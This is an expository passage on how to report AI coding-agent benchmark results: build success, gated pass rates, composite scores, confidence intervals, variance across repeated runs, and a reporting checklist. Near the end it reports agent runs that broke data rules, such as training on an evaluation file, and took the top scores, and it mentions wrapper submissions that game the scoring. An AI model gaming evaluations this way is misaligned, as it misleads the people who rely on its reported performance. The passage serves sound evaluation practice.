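In RepoMod-Bench, 83 of 84 submissions built, so the build rates hardly distinguish the agents. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls an evaluation saturated when it is "no longer a useful differentiator between highly-scoring models". Build success in RepoMod-Bench is saturated by that definition, and a critic could reasonably ask why anyone should report it.

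When a low test score is reported with a high build rate, readers can tell that failed builds are not the main cause. Codex CLI passed an average of 30.4% of the tests, and its build rate shows that only one of its 21 projects scored zero because of a failed build. Build success is also far from saturated on other tasks, such as the framework migrations in ScarfBench, and the only way to know whether it is saturated on a new set of tasks is to measure it. This takes almost no extra work, because the harness has to build the software anyway.

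A report can leave a saturated measure out of its main comparison. Lin (2026), in *BUILD-AND-FIND*, had agents write repositories and then had other agents answer multiple-choice questions about each repository's design. Lin based the main results on the 41 of 48 repositories that compiled and reported the other seven separately as diagnostics. The agents answered 96.7% of the questions about the 41 repositories correctly, but agents that saw only the questions, without any code, answered 97.2% correctly. Lin therefore used accuracy only as an entry requirement and compared how much code the agents had to read to find the answers. A benchmark in which nearly every program builds could likewise report the build rate in a note and rank agents by completion.

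The gated pass rate already includes build success, because it equals build success times the conditional pass rate. Adding build success to it when ranking agents would therefore count failed builds twice. The average of the two metrics is 67.5% for Agent A and 77.5% for Agent B, which penalizes A twice for the same four failed builds. Build success is still worth reporting separately, because readers can't recover the two factors from their product. A gated pass rate of 55% could come from 100% build success and a 55% conditional pass rate, or from 80% and 68.8%.

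The same ambiguity affects a single project's score. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (October 2026) notes that a zero can mean either that the agent delivered no acceptable repository or that it delivered one that scored at the bottom of the scale. The paper also counts failures by cause, and different causes call for different repairs. In one set of results, the agent left some modules unwritten in 84 cases, import or interface errors stopped the tests from loading in 61, and the agent ran out of attempts with tests still failing in 34.

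The most serious objection to reporting several numbers is that companies can quote only the most favorable one. The company behind Agent B could advertise "100% build success", and the company behind Agent A could advertise a 68.8% pass rate without mentioning that it excludes four projects. Even careful publishers usually show only one number. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, has both a rubric score with partial credit and a yes-or-no pass rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page charts only the rubric score, at each model's best reasoning setting. Epoch AI discloses that it omits the pass rate, but an advertiser might not disclose such an omission.

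Naming the headline measure before the runs start helps more with this problem than publishing only one number, because someone could still choose that number after seeing the results. The International Network's guide similarly recommends that evaluators specify what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it. Publishing every project's result also helps, because readers can then calculate whatever the headline leaves out.

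### Which scheme suits which decision

Benchmarks currently combine these measures in four main ways. The table applies each to the two invented agents.

| Scheme | Agent A | Agent B | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate numbers | 80% built, 55% of tests passed | 100% built, 55% of tests passed | Tracking capability over time |
| Completion rate, with builds as a diagnostic | 30% completed, 4 of 14 failures were failed builds | 0% completed, none of 20 failures was a failed build | Choosing a tool |
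| Survivors at each step (attempted, built, passed 90%, passed all) | 20, 16, 11, 6 | 20, 20, 0, 0 | Finding an agent's weak step |
| Composite score (70 points for building, up to 30 for tests) | 72.5 | 86.5 | Making a shortlist |

RepoMod-Bench reports two separate numbers, which suits tracking over time because the gated pass rate can rise long before any agent finishes a project. In ProgramBench's first results, for example, all nine models had a completion rate of zero, so only partial credit could distinguish them. When the gated pass rate rises, build success shows how much of the gain came from additional builds.

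The completion rate is better for choosing a tool because it estimates how often the buyer will get software that needs no further work, though the tests may miss some faults. OpenHarmony Bench uses the completion rate as its main metric and reports build rates as supporting information. The number of programs that nearly passed also matters to a buyer whose own developers will finish the work.

An agent's developers need to know which step to improve. As Gorinova and colleagues point out, a single score for the whole task shows that the agent failed but not which part needs repair. Counting the projects that remain after each stage, as ScarfBench does, at least shows where they fail. Agent A loses four projects at the build, five because they pass few tests, and five because they fall just short of the final threshold. Agent B loses all 20 between the build and the 90% mark. The count doesn't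 explain why projects fail, so developers still have to read the logs.

A composite score combines the metrics into one number, so a long list of agents is easy to sort, but the result depends heavily on the formula. The 70-point rule in the table is adapted from Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, which describes an index that averages three benchmarks with equal weight. In one of them, a version of FrontierCode, an attempt scores zero if it fails any "blocking" check and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all.

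If the build is the only blocking check, B beats A 86.5 to 72.5 even though B finished nothing. If every test is a blocking check, A wins 30 to 0. SWE Refactor Bench's formula is close to the second version, because a submission earns no points unless it passes every fixed check. The choice of blocking checks can therefore decide which agent ranks higher.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page says its index is useful for quick comparison but should be read alongside the results for each benchmark, because agents with similar overall scores can have different strengths.

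Composites are also hard to track over time. The index went through eight versions between May and November 2026. Of its three original benchmarks, one is no longer included, one has a different set of tasks, and one has the same tasks but has changed its grading four times. A July change replaced partial credit with a rule that an answer must meet every criterion. Scores may therefore rise or fall between versions even when the agents have not changed.

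### How much 21 projects can show

Whole-system benchmarks have few projects, which is a problem for all four schemes. In RepoMod-Bench, Codex CLI's build rate is 4.8 percentage points below the other agents', but that gap comes from one project out of 21, so it is weak evidence that Codex CLI builds less reliably.

A confidence interval shows how weak the evidence from a small number of projects is. The usual 95% interval for a rate p measured on n projects is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For 20 of 21, this formula gives a range of 86% to 104%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. For 21 of 21, it gives exactly 100%, even though 21 successes don't prove that the agent never fails.

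Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on thousands of simulated evaluations whose true success rates they knew. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which has these endpoints:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

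The Wilson interval stays between 0% and 100%, and it doesn't shrink to zero width after a perfect score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends it for yes-or-no results from small samples.

| Projects built | Build success | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 21 | 95.2% | about 77% to 99% |
| 21 of 21 | 100% | about 85% to 100% |

The two intervals overlap almost completely. An agent with a perfect record on 21 projects could still fail to build one project in seven.

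When two agents attempt the same projects, comparing their results project by project is more informative than comparing their intervals. Agent A finished six projects that B didn't, and B finished none that A didn't. If each such project were equally likely to favor either agent, all six would favor the same one only about 3% of the time. B also built four projects that A didn't, and A built none that B didn't. Under the same assumption, all four would favor the same agent 12.5% of the time. The evidence that A finishes more projects is therefore fairly good, but B's perfect build record could be luck.

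### Why thousands of tests add little certainty

RepoMod-Bench has 11,616 tests, but its pass rate is less precise than the formula for independent results would imply, because tests of the same program often fail together. In one translation of tokei, for example, a single mistake caused about 189 of the 196 tests to fail.

The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, can take this into account. Bowyer and colleagues give a formula for results that come in groups, which in this case are projects. It can be written as:

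standard error = √(sum over projects of (tests passed − tests expected)²) ÷ total number of tests

The "tests expected" are the number of tests a project would pass at the agent's overall rate. The differences between tests passed and tests expected are small if failures are spread evenly across projects, but large if the tests within each project pass or fail together, which also makes the standard error large.

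Claude Code passed 26.9% of all tests in Li and colleagues' study. If the tests were independent, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points, but applying the grouped formula to the published per-project results gives 9.8. For estimating how Claude Code would do on other projects, the 11,616 tests provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, or roughly one per project. Even 9.8 may be too low, because Bowyer and colleagues found that the grouped formula also underestimates uncertainty in small samples.

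Averaging by project avoids the false precision, but the results are still uncertain. Claude Code's macro average was almost 18 points higher than Codex CLI's, the largest gap between any two agents in the benchmark. The 95% interval for that gap, calculated from the differences on each project, runs from about −1 to 36 points. Claude Code was probably the better of the two at this kind of task, but 21 projects are not quite enough to be sure.

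These calculations treat the 21 projects as a sample of the software people might want to port. Someone who cares only about these projects can ignore the uncertainty from sampling, but the agents might still score differently if they ran again.

### Why repeated runs matter

A language model normally picks its output partly at random, and a different early choice can lead an agent to a different design. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each agent configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the models to their least random mode didn't remove the variation. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from a single run, which could be chance. RepoMod-Bench has only 21 projects, each run once, so its results are probably noisier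 still.

An average score can stay stable while individual results vary between runs. The benchmark *AgentLens* (July 2026) ran the same configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times, and the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But of the 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

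Repeated runs also make it possible to measure the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and the chance that they all do. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. The first measure matters to a buyer who can test several versions and keep the best one, and the second to a buyer who has to accept whatever the agent produces.

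Picking a good result takes far fewer runs than ranking agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Scores typically varied more between runs of the same combination than between the averages of the six combinations. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking combinations reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, but keeping the best of three runs was enough to improve the delivered program.

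The best attempt must also follow the task's rules. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about data, for example by training on a file reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore recommend reporting compliance alongside quality. Whole-system benchmarks need the same check, because a wrapper around the original program can also earn a top score.

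More runs can't make up for a small set of projects. *EvoWeb* (October 2026), a benchmark with 32 web applications, repeated its evaluation three times for some models and found that a gap of 0.001 between two of them was well within the noise. The paper notes that its noise figures don't include the effect of choosing those 32 applications. Adding projects would help, but large ones can take a long time to run. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page describes a benchmark with 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig, and a limit of 20 hours for each. Three runs of one agent could take up to 2,040 hours.

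### What a report should state

Published guidance already asks for most of what these problems require. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2026, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can rest on unstated assumptions, mix up different notions of performance or fail to measure uncertainty accurately. Build rate and pass rate are two different notions of performance, and the International Network's guide tells evaluators to measure the components of an ability separately. The guide formally excludes agents from its scope but says that many of its practices apply to them.

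*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* includes a checklist for agentic benchmarks. Its reporting criteria include measures of statistical significance, guidance on interpreting the results, and comparisons with a non-AI baseline and a trivial agent. None of the ten popular benchmarks assessed against the checklist in 2025 met all the reporting criteria.

Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require that entries state the versions of the model, scaffold, environment and dataset. Entries should also state the time limit. Buchanan and colleagues found that a longer limit closed a 20-point gap between two scaffolds running GPT-5.4, so the original gap mostly reflected a difference in speed.

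Besides these details and the number of runs, a report on build success and test pass rate should state:

- The build definition, including the exact command, what counted as success, whether the program had to start, and whether the rate describes the first build or the final one.
- The denominator, including how the report treats failed builds, missing submissions and excluded projects. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, for example, documents how 1,309 candidate repositories became 522 scored tasks.
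- The averaging rule, meaning whether each project or each test counts equally and whether failed builds count as zero.
- The spread across projects, ideally as a table with each project's build result, pass rate and number of tests. Readers can calculate the full completion rate from it.
- The reference solution's score in the same environment, with the date of the run. Among the 28 faulty tasks that Buchanan and colleagues found in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 43% had problems caused by outside changes after release, such as new package versions.
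- The empty submission's score on both metrics. If the agent starts with working software, this means the unchanged repository.
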